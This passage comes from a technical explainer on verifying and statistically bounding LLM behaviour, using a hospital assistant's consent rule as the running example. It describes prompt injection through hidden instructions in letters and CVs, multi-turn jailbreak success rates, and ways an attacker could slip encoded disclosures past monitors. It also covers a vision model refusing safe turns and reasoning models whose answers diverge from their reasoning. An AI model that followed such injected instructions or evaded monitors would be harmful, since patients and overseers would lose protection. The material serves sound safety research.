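Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the general form of a claim about a network's weights. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a property ψ of outputs, the claim is:

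```
for every x in X,   ψ(f(x)) holds
```

A verifier usually searches for an input in X that violates ψ. Any such input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the claim. For the hospital's rule, X would contain every prompt that asks for a message to an insurer and shows no consent. X would be a problem even if ψ avoided defining "reveals the diagnosis" and required only that the next word not be "diabetes".

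### Too many prompts to check

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts of exactly 20 tokens is:

```
50,000^20  =  5^20 × 10^80  ≈  10^94
```

A computer that checked a trillion trillion prompts per second would need about 10^70 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Real prompts often have thousands of tokens.

Random sampling can't prove that a model always follows a rule. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every prompt, because any prompt it skips may break the rule. They conclude that a practical proof needs a structured input set, such as all texts that match a pattern, so that one calculation can cover many inputs.

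### Bound propagation

The most common structured set is a small region around one input. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The verifier lets one or more embeddings vary slightly, then uses bound propagation to compute, operation by operation, a range that must contain every possible result.

Attention is the operation that distinguishes transformers. An attention head multiplies a "query" from the current token by a "key" from each token to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' "values".

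A toy attention head classifies a two-token review as "positive" if the head's output is above zero. The current token's embedding is a single number x, which can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. Its query is x, its key is 2x and its value is x. The other token is fixed, with a score of 0 and a value of −1.

| Quantity | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Query | x | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Key | 2x | 1.8 to 2.2 |
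| Score s | query × key | 1.62 to 2.42 |
| Weight w on the current token | eˢ / (eˢ + 1) | 0.834 to 0.919 |
| Output | w·x − (1 − w) | 0.584 to 0.930 |

The output is always above zero, so the head classifies every x in the region as "positive". This short calculation covers infinitely many inputs, and certificates for real classifiers have the same form. *Faith* (2022), a paper on speeding up such calculations, gives an example in which the probability of "positive" is at least 0.4 and that of "negative" is at most 0.39, so no permitted change to the input can alter the classification.

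The ranges in the toy example are nearly exact, but in a deep network they quickly become too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate why with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. Let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Then y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that stores only ranges computes −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, and therefore −4 to 4 for their sum. This range is too wide because the stored ranges don't include the fact that y₁ and y₂ can't both be large at once, and every layer can add another error of this kind.

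Better methods, such as CROWN, store linear formulas in the original inputs instead of plain ranges, so the x₂ terms cancel as they should. Operations that aren't linear need a straight line or plane above and another below. For the product of query q and key k in the toy head, one valid lower bound is

```
q · k   ≥   1.8q + 0.9k − 1.62
```

At q = 1 and k = 2 it gives 1.98, slightly below the true value of 2. A verifier works through a transformer layer as follows:

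1. It carries the formulas through the linear maps that produce queries, keys and values, which adds no error.
2. It bounds each product of a query and a key, then adds the products to get the scores.
3. It bounds the exponential of each score, the sum of the exponentials, and the division that gives the weights.
4. It bounds the products of weights and values.
5. It bounds the activation functions in the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately.

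After the last layer, the verifier computes a lower bound on the right answer's score minus its rival's score over the whole input region. A bound above zero proves that the right answer outscores its rival for every input in the region. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because some input in the region may change the answer or the bound may be too loose. Complete verifiers then split the region into smaller ones and try again, which can take exponential time.

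### From review classifiers to GPT-2

Shi, Zhang and colleagues introduced the first such method for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). They trained small models with one to three layers to decide whether a review was favorable. For each of ten test sentences, they measured how far one word's embedding could move before the certificate failed. They also tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and measured the distance to the nearest one that changed the answer.

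On Yelp reviews, using ordinary straight-line distance, they obtained these averages:

| Layers | Certified distance | Certified distance using plain ranges | Distance to the nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 0.00031 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.00000022 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.00000000071 | 1.090 |

The certificate covered about half the distance to the nearest harmful word with one layer but only 7% with three, although the three-layer models weren't much more fragile. Shi and colleagues simplified layer normalization, an operation that rescales each token's numbers, to make the bounds tighter. They left out BERT, a well-known language model of the time, because it was too challenging.

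Larger computers help with only part of this. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the verifier's data between two graphics processors, which cut peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for a network with one very wide hidden layer. For deeper networks, this split forced the verifier to fall back on plain ranges for some layers, and the bounds on a six-layer digit classifier moved by more than 700 units. Another way of splitting the data left the bounds unchanged but saved less memory. They tested simple networks and image classifiers. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) calls formal verification computationally intractable and uses statistical estimates for language models instead.

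*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) appears to give the strongest deterministic certificates for a trained general-purpose language model. Ataei tested his method on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. When the region around the input shrinks tenfold, his bound's excess over the true worst case shrinks about a hundredfold, while the range of the head's output shrinks only tenfold, so the certificate is almost exact for small enough regions. His bound was tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

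Each of these certificates bounds one number read from one head. The perturbations apply to the tokens after earlier layers have processed them. The certificates don't establish what the whole network will output, even for GPT-2 small, which has far fewer parameters than current models.

### Consent can depend on one word

A robustness certificate shows that a small change to the input leaves the answer the same, but the hospital's rule sometimes requires the answer to change. "The patient has consented" and "The patient has not consented" differ by one word, and the assistant is allowed to send the diagnosis only in the first case. If a certificate covered both sentences, it would prove that the assistant either breaks the rule or refuses a permitted request.

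For the same reason, a general limit on how sharply the network's output can change with its input wouldn't help. Agarwal and colleagues argue that such limits blur attention, which often has to put its weight on a single token, and that the resulting certificates are too weak to justify the blurring.

Prompt injection also falls outside the certified region, because adding a paragraph to an insurer's letter changes the input by much more than a shift of 0.07 in one word's embedding. Generated text is also harder to verify than the single score covered by the certificates above. The network runs 200 times to write an email of 200 tokens, and a verifier would have to follow every possible continuation.

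Even a perfect verifier couldn't make the weights respond to a revocation that the harness never passed on to the model.

A narrow version of the rule is provable. Suppose the harness fills in a fixed template with one of 1,000 diagnoses, one of 200 insurers and "yes" or "no" for consent, and the model may answer only "send" or "refuse". The hospital could run all 400,000 possible prompts and check the answers. If the software always computes the same answer for the same prompt, this would prove the rule for that template. But adding a free-text field, such as a clinician's note, would bring back the 10^94 cases. Even with the fixed template, it would be easier for the harness to read the consent field itself.

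### How hard verification is in principle

Several theorems show that no general method can verify every network efficiently. They make different assumptions:

| Question | Assumptions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does a network keep its answer throughout a region? | The network uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero | NP-complete |
| How large can one attention head's output become? | Each token varies within a box, including the one that supplies the query | NP-hard, even with two tokens |
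| The same question | The query is fixed, or each token has a list of possible substitutes | Efficiently solvable |
| Does any input make a transformer give a particular answer? | Inputs may have any length and the arithmetic is not limited to a fixed precision | Undecidable |
| The same question | Each number has a fixed number of digits | Decidable, but in some cases takes at least exponential time |

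NP-hard problems have no known efficient general method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the result for ReLU networks to the 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier. Ataei proved the results for single heads and showed that the worst case is hard even to approximate once the attention scores can change by a constant amount. He traces the difficulty to multiplying a varying query by varying keys, not to the softmax. Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange proved the last two results in a 2024 paper on transformer encoders, which read a whole text at once.

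These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a proof for a particular model. The undecidability result also doesn't apply directly to deployed models, because their precision and input length are limited. These limits make the question decidable but don't provide a practical way to answer it, as with exact guards for bounded outputs.

Ataei's positive result for lists of substitutes comes closest to addressing a question about text. A hospital could in principle use it to find the exact worst case for one attention head when "diabetes" may be replaced by any of 500 other diagnoses, but it would still need bounds for the rest of the network.

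### Turning a transformer into an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the network with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that existing verification tools can analyze. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and gives each string a number, such as the probability that a model produces it. It calculates this number by multiplying the weights along each path the string can take through the states and adding up the results.

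Their conversion starts with a transformer that has one attention layer. They rewrite attention as a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and updates a small memory. For a given query, the memory needs only the total weight so far and the average value so far. Suppose that the exponentials of two scores are 1 and 3, and the tokens' values are 2 and 6:

| After reading | Total weight | Average value |
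|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Token 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | (1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 4 = 5 |

Attention gives the same answer, 5. The published formula then divides by the total weight again, which would give 1.25. Removing the extra division fixes this. A more serious limitation is that every update uses the last token's query, so that token must be known before the machine starts reading. A different last token generally requires a different machine.

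The next step is to build a large table whose rows are possible beginnings of a text and whose columns are possible endings. Each cell contains the network's output for the two joined together. If the table's rank, the number of independent patterns in it, is a small number r, then an automaton with r states reproduces the network exactly up to a chosen length. If the rank is not small, the method keeps only the strongest patterns.

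Agarwal and colleagues bound the total error by ε + γ + 2δ, where ε is the recurrent network's own distance from the distribution of interest, γ is the error on short texts, and δ is the probability of texts beyond the length limit. The automaton therefore approximately preserves the probabilities of short texts but loses detail about long and rare texts, which may be the ones that break a context rule. If the total error is 1% and the automaton never reveals a diagnosis, the model might still do so in up to about 1% of its outputs.

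The table is also far too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, it has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, which makes roughly 6 × 10^18 cells. Allowing 20 tokens on each side would require 10^94 rows. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this exponential growth kept them from trying the method on real transformers. Their theorem also covers only one layer, while the smallest GPT-2 has twelve. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* uses a related method, probabilistic model checking, which computes how likely a property is to hold instead of whether it always holds.

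### Proofs from an explanation of the network

Bound propagation applies the same procedure to every network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from an explanation of how a particular network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand.

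"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies tiny transformers with one attention layer, trained to return the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but this becomes infeasible for larger problems. An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof. If the attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, the proof only has to check how much more the head attends to larger numbers than to smaller ones, and bound how much the other numbers can affect the output. These checks involve small groups of numbers instead of every combination of four.

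Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on accuracy. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that looked like noise. A proof has to assume the worst about each unexplained piece, and these assumptions add up, even though the pieces often cancel in practice.

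Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs to check. For many of the networks, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and ran about three times as fast as checking every pair.

These proofs cover every input in a small set, but they establish only average accuracy. In the task with four numbers, 95% accuracy would permit more than 800,000 wrong answers. The hospital would need a bound of exactly 100% for its rule, and an explanation of how a large language model represents consent, diagnoses and insurers.

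### Blocking attention between trust levels

An engineer can change a network to make a proof easy, instead of analyzing a finished one. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) applies this approach to prompt injection with a method called Contextual Integrity Verification, which labels every token with one of five trust levels. From highest to lowest, these are system instructions, the user's messages, tool results, documents and web pages. A cryptographic signature protects each label from forgery. Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between tokens, and the method blocks it between certain levels by setting the attention weights between their tokens to exactly zero.

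Gupta claims noninterference between the levels. If token p has less trust than token q, then changing p can't affect the network's internal state at q. The proof is an induction over the layers:

- Before the first layer, the state at q is q's own embedding, which doesn't depend on p.
- Suppose that after some layer, no state at a token more trusted than p depends on p. In the next layer, q takes information only from tokens at least as trusted as itself. All of them are more trusted than p, so the new state at q doesn't depend on p either.
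- The other operations process each token separately, so they add no dependence.

This argument requires a mask that prevents trusted tokens from attending to less trusted ones. The mask printed in the paper does the opposite, blocking attention when the query has *less* trust than the key. Tokens in an insurer's letter therefore can't attend to the system instructions, but tokens in the system instructions could attend to the letter. This protects secrets in the instructions, whereas the theorem is about protecting the instructions from attackers.

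Reversing the inequality corrects the theorem, but the corrected version adds little for an ordinary prompt, because LLMs that generate text already prevent each token from attending to later ones. System instructions normally come first, so the states at their tokens never depend on a letter that follows.

An attack succeeds through the tokens that the model generates after it has read the letter. Gupta gives each generated token the lowest trust level in its history. Suppose a clinician asks for a summary of an insurer's letter, labeled as web text, and the letter contains a hidden request to send the diagnosis:

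| Label of the answer | Mask | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web, by Gupta's rule | As printed | It can draw on the letter but not on the clinician's request. |
| Web, by Gupta's rule | Reversed | It can draw on both, so the hidden request can steer it. |
| User, against Gupta's rule | Reversed | The hidden request can't affect it, but it can't summarize the letter. |

The attack in the second row doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem protects only tokens with more trust than the letter, and the answer has only the same trust. To protect the answer, the method would have to keep it from using the letter at all, which would recreate the division between a planner and a quarantined reader inside one network. The harness could still refuse a tool call that carries the low label.

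Gupta tested the method on Llama-3-8B with 346 attack prompts. None succeeded, whereas without a defense, 54% and 48% of the prompts in the two sets did. The repaired theorem can't explain this result, because it doesn't protect the answers. The printed mask could explain some of it, since an answer with the user's trust level can't attend to the system instructions and so can't reveal them. But such an answer can't follow the instructions either, so an instruction never to send a diagnosis without consent would have no effect. Gupta also reports replacing 20 decoder layers, but Llama-3-8B has 32. If the other 12 had no mask, neither version of the theorem would apply to the tested model.

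Despite its name, the method covers only a small part of contextual integrity. It ranks the sources of text but doesn't represent the recipient, the patient or the patient's consent.

### Measuring influence

If low-trust text enters the model's input and its label spreads to everything after it, a measure of influence could show which of those labels are necessary. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents such a measure, Geometric Information Flow, which estimates how much a passage of the prompt affects the next token.

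The definition starts by adding small random changes, drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ, to the passage's embeddings. Each change can shift the model's probabilities for the next token. The mutual information between the change and the token measures how much seeing the token reveals about the change. If the passage has no effect, the mutual information is zero.

Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues approximate the network near the prompt by a linear one. A matrix M describes how strongly a change in each direction shifts the probabilities. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are its eigenvalues, which give the strength along its main directions, the measure is:

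```
GIF  =  ½ log(1 + τλ₁)  +  ½ log(1 + τλ₂)  +  …
```

For a passage with a single nonzero eigenvalue of 3 and a variance of 0.1, the result is ½ log 1.3, or about 0.19 bits. Štorek and colleagues proved, and checked in Lean, that the measure is "locally sound":

```
true information   ≤   GIF + o(τ)      as τ → 0
```

The term o(τ) is an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as τ shrinks, so the theorem guarantees that the measure doesn't understate the influence of very small changes by a significant proportion. It doesn't bound the error for any particular τ. It also assumes that, near the prompt, the linear approximation's error grows no faster than the square of the size of the change.

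Replacing a word is usually not a very small change. Suppose part of a network computes max(0, x − 1), and x is 0 for the current letter. Small changes to x have no effect, so the measure is zero. A different letter with x = 2 would activate this part and might change the reply completely. The theorem remains true because it covers only inputs very close to the letter the model read. Noninterference requires the same reply for every possible letter.

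The measure is still informative about a particular run. In an example from the paper, an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, and the model does so. The measure attributes 82 bits of influence to the hidden instruction, 27 to the hiring criteria and 16 to the rest. A harness could use such a result to stop the recommendation.

Štorek and colleagues report empirical results from three benchmarks, where the measure found nearly all harmful influences. Combined with a small model that makes the final decision, it matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 as a judge, at a much lower cost. The system estimates the sum of M's eigenvalues from random samples instead of computing M in full, so the local guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. The theorem requires about 400 samples for the estimate to be within 10% of the true sum with 99% probability,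 and each sample requires passes through the network.

The researchers also found that scores from a small model often carried over to a model up to 200 times larger. That would help hospitals that use a closed model, because calculating the scores requires access to a model's weights. But a theorem about the small model's derivatives doesn't apply to the large one. Štorek and colleagues state that their Lean proof certifies the mathematics under its assumptions and doesn't verify any deployed model. If the harness removed the "untrusted" label from every passage with a low score, an attacker could look for text whose influence the local measure doesn't detect.

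## Bounds on how often a rule is broken

Proofs over all inputs don't yet cover whole emails written by a large model. A hospital that can't prove its assistant never reveals a diagnosis may still be able to show that the assistant rarely does. The hospital can calculate an upper limit on how often this happens from the probabilities the model gives to each next token, or run the assistant many times and count the violations.

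### A tree of likely continuations

A tree of everything a model might write would be too large to build, but a few tokens usually carry most of the probability at each step. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, found that the three most likely tokens carry more than 90% of the probability on average for Google's Gemma models. Their program, LLMChecker, follows the most likely tokens at each step until their probabilities add up to a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k. It assigns the remaining probability to a dead end.

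Suppose the hospital assistant has written "The patient has", and LLMChecker follows two more tokens with α = 0.9 and k = 3. The most likely next tokens are "an" (60%), "been" (25%) and "diabetes" (10%). The token "appointment" follows "an" with 90% probability, and "discharged" follows "been" with the same probability.

| Continuation | Calculation | Probability | Names a diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
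| "an appointment" | 0.60 × 0.90 | 54% | No |
| "been discharged" | 0.25 × 0.90 | 22.5% | No |
| "diabetes" and any next token | 0.10 | 10% | Yes |
| Everything else | The remainder | 13.5% | Unknown |

The user asks questions in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which attaches probabilities to temporal operators such as F ("eventually"). The query

```
P( F diagnosis > 0 )
```

asks how likely the text is to name a diagnosis at some point. LLMChecker would answer 10%. The true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 23.5%, because the dead end may contain other diagnoses. For a query of this kind, the answer is therefore a lower limit on the risk, whereas a context rule needs an upper one.

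Gross and colleagues tested Llama 2, two sizes of Gemma, Mistral, Genstruct and BERT, all small and now old. In one query, they calculated the probability that the text after "The player won because" would lean toward male terms within five tokens. It was 3.65% for Mistral-7B and 0.20% for Gemma-2B. With α set to 0.8, the program could ignore up to a fifth of the probability at every step, or up to 67% over five steps, and more where the limit k stopped it early. Mistral's tree had about 255,000 states and took 13 hours to build and check.

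A lower limit is useful when it is high. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 33% probability of producing text that scored above 90 for similarity to the original after five tokens. The contents of the dead end cannot reduce that figure.

### BEAVER

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, keep track of the unexplored probability and include it in the result. Let V be the total probability of the replies that BEAVER has found to break the rule, and U the total probability of everything it has not yet resolved. Then:

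```
V   ≤   probability of breaking the rule   ≤   V + U
```

In the toy example, the bounds are 10% and 23.5%. They are valid whenever the program stops, and running it longer can only bring them closer together.

BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished text. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one text per run of the model can resolve everything above a chosen probability ε in fewer runs. A text is never more probable than its own beginning, so every beginning of a text above ε is also above ε, and any method must extend them all to reach that text. BEAVER extends only those beginnings. At any given length, fewer than 1/ε texts have a probability above ε, so for ε = 0.001 and replies of 32 tokens, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 runs. Each unresolved text then has a probability of at most ε, but their total can be larger, so the gap between the upper and lower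 bounds can stay wide.

Moon and Varshney describe BEAVER as a method for constraints on prefixes, which are safety properties of the text, such as a ban on listed phrases. The revised version accepts as a checker any deterministic program that judges a complete reply. The checker reads only the reply, so the hospital would have to handle the context outside it. It could use one checker, which forbids diagnoses, for prompts from cases without consent, and another for prompts from cases with consent.

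The tests covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and 300 prompts for each of three tasks. A prompt counted as "risky" if the model broke the rule with more than 10% probability, and as "safe" otherwise. For comparison, Wadhwa and colleagues drew random replies and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On a task about toxic language, the results included:

| Model | Method | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
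|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | BEAVER | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Random replies | 52 | 0 | 248 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | BEAVER | 279 | 1 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Random replies | 34 | 0 | 266 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BEAVER | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random replies | 4 | 64 | 232 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. It is much better at identifying risky prompts than at confirming safe ones, and a prompt counted as "safe" may still break the rule one time in ten. For Qwen3-4B, the unresolved probability on this task averaged 22%, so BEAVER could not have come close to proving an upper limit of 0.1%.

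The replies were also short, at most 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models. Its results apply when replies are sampled from those probabilities unchanged (a "temperature" of 1), and other settings need a separate calculation.

BEAVER can also test whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues had two reasoning models write code. When the draft in the reasoning was secure, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. A hospital monitor that read only the assistant's reasoning could similarly miss violations in its answers.

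### Counting violations in a sample

For long emails or a closed model, the hospital can draw requests at random, run the assistant on them and count the violations. Suppose it finds none in 3,000 independent runs. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^3000. The Clopper-Pearson method finds the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^3000  =  0.05      →      p  ≈  0.000998
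```

The hospital can state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 0.1%, because at any higher rate fewer than one in twenty samples of this size would contain no violations. That bound still allows about 1,000 violations in a million uses. A single violation in the sample would raise it to about 0.16%, and lowering it to one in a million would require about three million runs without a violation.

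The calculation assumes that the runs are sampled independently from the uses the hospital wants the bound to cover, and that whoever judges the emails recognizes every violation. If all 3,000 runs used the same prompt, the bound would apply only to that prompt. *C-SafeGen* (2026) similarly uses a calibration sample to bound the risk of a model that generates text under safeguards, taking the smaller of two upper bounds.

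A bound on single replies says little about repeated use. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the probability of at least one harmful reply in k attempts, when each has probability q, as

```
1 − (1 − q)^k
```

If each reply has a q = 0.1% chance of breaking the rule, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one reply that breaks it. Tests that examine only the model's most likely reply can miss this risk. In a 50-turn conversation, if each turn is safe with at least 99% probability whatever came before, multiplying the bounds guarantees only a 60.5% chance that every turn is safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by grouping similar stretches of a conversation.

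### Sampling whole conversations

Sampling complete conversations and judging each as a unit avoids the multiplication. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* with a system called C3LLM. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they had language models write related but milder questions and kept 100. They linked questions with similar meanings into a graph and sampled conversations from it in four ways. For example, one followed links at random, and another adapted to the model's refusals. They sampled 50 conversations for each specification, which is one goal paired with one way of sampling, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

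These are the median 95% intervals for the probability of a catastrophic answer in the cybercrime conversations. Here the questions came in random order, some with an added jailbreak, a text meant to make a model ignore its safety training:

| Model | Interval |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1% to 93.5% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2% to 89.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4% to 66.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6% to 31.4% |
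| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8% to 20.5% |
| Nova Premier | 0.0% to 7.1% |

Newer models have replaced most of these. The interval for Nova Premier is what 50 conversations without a violation would produce, and even that result is consistent with a catastrophic answer in as many as one conversation in 14. This upper limit is slightly higher than the 3,000-run calculation would suggest, because part of a two-sided interval's 5% error is assigned to the lower end.

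The sampling method matters as much as the choice of model. When the conversations followed links in the graph and ended on a question close to the harmful goal, the interval for Claude Sonnet 4 rose to between 19.5% and 46.7%. Wang and colleagues also found that models often refuse a harmful question on its own but answer it after a few others, even unrelated ones. A hospital that tested its assistant on single requests could miss a disclosure that occurs only in the fifth message.

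### Lumos

Someone has to define the distribution the prompts come from. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a small programming language for this. The programmer defines a graph of the things that can vary, and the program picks parts of it at random to build independent prompts. For the hospital, the graph could contain recipients, diagnoses, purposes and states of consent. Each sample would be a complete context with a known right answer, so this method suits a context rule better than a list of test questions does.

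Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test models that advise a self-driving car from camera images. When asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, Qwen2-VL answered correctly with a probability between 78% and 88% in clear weather, but only 3% to 10% in heavy rain. The correct answer was always "yes", so the model erred by refusing turns it could have made. Chaudhary and colleagues call the result in rain a critical safety failure. The statistics are sound, but they measure agreement with an answer key that counts a cautious refusal as a failure.

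They also combined Lumos with BEAVER. Each of ten specifications put random jailbreaks in front of one request for a private email address. BEAVER calculated bounds on the probability that Qwen3-4B would keep the address private for 50 such prompts, and a statistical formula extended these bounds to the whole distribution. On average, the probability was between 52% and 76%, so the model leaked the address at least 24% of the time. Using one ordinary reply per prompt instead, they estimated this probability at 94% to 99%. The two results are compatible because BEAVER used the model's raw probabilities, while the ordinary replies came from its default settings. A hospital that reported only one of these results would have to state which settings it applied to.

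### Uncertain facts in a policy

A monitor may also have to rely on probabilities. It can look up an email's recipient, but it may have only a classifier's estimate of whether the attachment contains private data. The usual solution is to treat the data as private only if the estimate reaches a threshold. Suppose a classifier estimates a 45% probability that one message mentions a confidential client and a 25% probability that another does. With a threshold of 50%, the monitor treats both as harmless and lets the agent send a text based on them, although the probability that at least one mentions the client could be as high as 70%.

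In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) keep these estimates as probabilities. Their policies use two kinds of uncertain judgment: whether a file or message is sensitive, and whether a tool such as a redaction program has failed. Engineers can bound a tool's failure rate by testing the tool and applying the Clopper-Pearson method to the results. Fixed rules track how sensitivity passes from file to file, much as Tether's labels do. Before data is sent out, the monitor calculates an upper bound on the probability that the data is sensitive, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

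Their main example is easy to adapt to the hospital. The assistant redacts a patient's record, adds a letter, and prepares to send the combined file to an insurer. The record has a 90% chance of being sensitive and the letter a 20% chance, and redaction fails 10% of the time.

| Assumption | Redacted record is still sensitive | Combined file is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| All three facts are independent | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2% |
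| Nothing is known about how they are related | At most 10% | At most 10% + 20% = 30% |

In the worst case, redaction fails only on sensitive records, and the letter is sensitive only when redaction worked. If the hospital blocks any file with a risk of 30% or more, it will let this one through if it assumes independence.

Assuming independence can produce a much larger error. If a redaction program misses a name 10% of the time and the assistant runs it twice, multiplying the failure rates gives a 1% risk that both runs miss the name. But a program that misses a name once will probably miss it again, and then the risk is still 10%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore assume nothing about how the facts are related, unless an engineer states that certain facts are independent or tend to occur together.

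Finding the exact worst case for n facts means considering all 2^n combinations of true and false. The researchers replace this with a smaller problem that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. Every real distribution satisfies the smaller problem's constraints, so the maximum of the smaller problem can't be lower than the true worst case. It can be higher, in which case the monitor blocks more than it needs to.

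They tested the method on recorded agent runs, with randomly generated probabilities for the uncertain facts. On a set of shell-command tasks, with a risk limit of 20%, the results were:

| Method | Share of over-limit runs that it blocked | Share of its blocks that were over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The new method | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier method that also gives upper bounds | 100% | 97.9% |
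| Simulation that assumes independence | 60.0% | 100% |
| A yes-or-no threshold for each fact | 71.6% | 98.6% |

The new method took 0.2 seconds on average, compared with one second for Praline. "Over the limit" means that the exact worst-case risk exceeded 20%, so the table shows how closely each method matches that calculation, not how many real leaks it would have stopped. The 100% in the first column also follows from the proof. Solko-Breslin and colleagues left out tasks with more than 12 facts and rules because they couldn't calculate the exact risk for them.

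The worst-case bound can become too cautious in long runs. If the assistant combines 100 files that each have a 1% probability of being sensitive, the bound on the probability that at least one is sensitive is 100%, because it allows for the case where no two files are sensitive at once. If the files were independent, the probability would be about 63%. The researchers acknowledge that their bound can drift toward 100% as a run continues, and the monitor would then block everything.

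### An attacker who chooses the input

Suppose one ordinary request in a million contains wording that makes the assistant reveal a diagnosis. A sample of 3,000 requests will almost certainly miss it, and the bound of 0.1% will be correct. But an insurer who discovers the wording can include it in every email and get the assistant to reveal a diagnosis every time.

BEAVER's bounds hold for a particular prompt whoever sends it, but an attacker can send a different one. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker can't change how often the tools fail. They suggest that this assumption is reasonable if the tools process only trusted data or resist manipulation, but they don't test it. If an insurer asks the assistant by email to encode the diagnosis, a detector that misses 1% of ordinary diagnoses might miss all the encoded ones. The monitor's bound would then be unreliable, even if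 calculated correctly, because the 1% miss rate would no longer apply.

A bound obtained by sampling from a collection of known attacks applies only to attackers who use attacks from that collection. Randori's two failures in 1,296 attacked runs do not bound how often attackers succeed, because those runs repeated 144 fixed combinations of task and attack.

Lower bounds on risk are more reliable than upper bounds when an attacker chooses the prompts. For each of the five models in the BEAVER study, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the privacy task were risky, with 95% confidence. (The paper's introduction applies the 42% figure to all three tasks, but its detailed results go as low as 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxic language.) An attacker can do at least this well by picking prompts at random from the same distribution, and probably better by choosing carefully. These methods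 can therefore show that a system is unsafe against an attacker, but not that it is safe.

### Users who differ from the sample

No attacker is needed for a bound to fail. Suppose the hospital tests its assistant when nearly all requests come from fixed forms, and a year later half of them are free text:

| Type of request | Violation rate | Share in the sample | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
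| Fixed form | 0.05% | 95% | 50% |
| Free text | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| **Overall violation rate** | | **0.0975%** | **0.525%** |

The assistant hasn't changed, but it now breaks the rule more than five times as often. The hospital can allow for such shifts if it can limit their size. If no request becomes more than c times as common as in the sampled distribution, the violation rate grows by at most a factor of c. Here free text became ten times as common, so a bound of 0.1% would become 1%. If requests appear that the sampled distribution didn't include, such as letters in a new language, no finite c exists and this method gives no guarantee.

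Replacing the model has the same effect as replacing the users, since the old sample contains no information about the new model. A proof under the arbitrary-oracle assumption would still hold for the new model.

### What such a rule may claim

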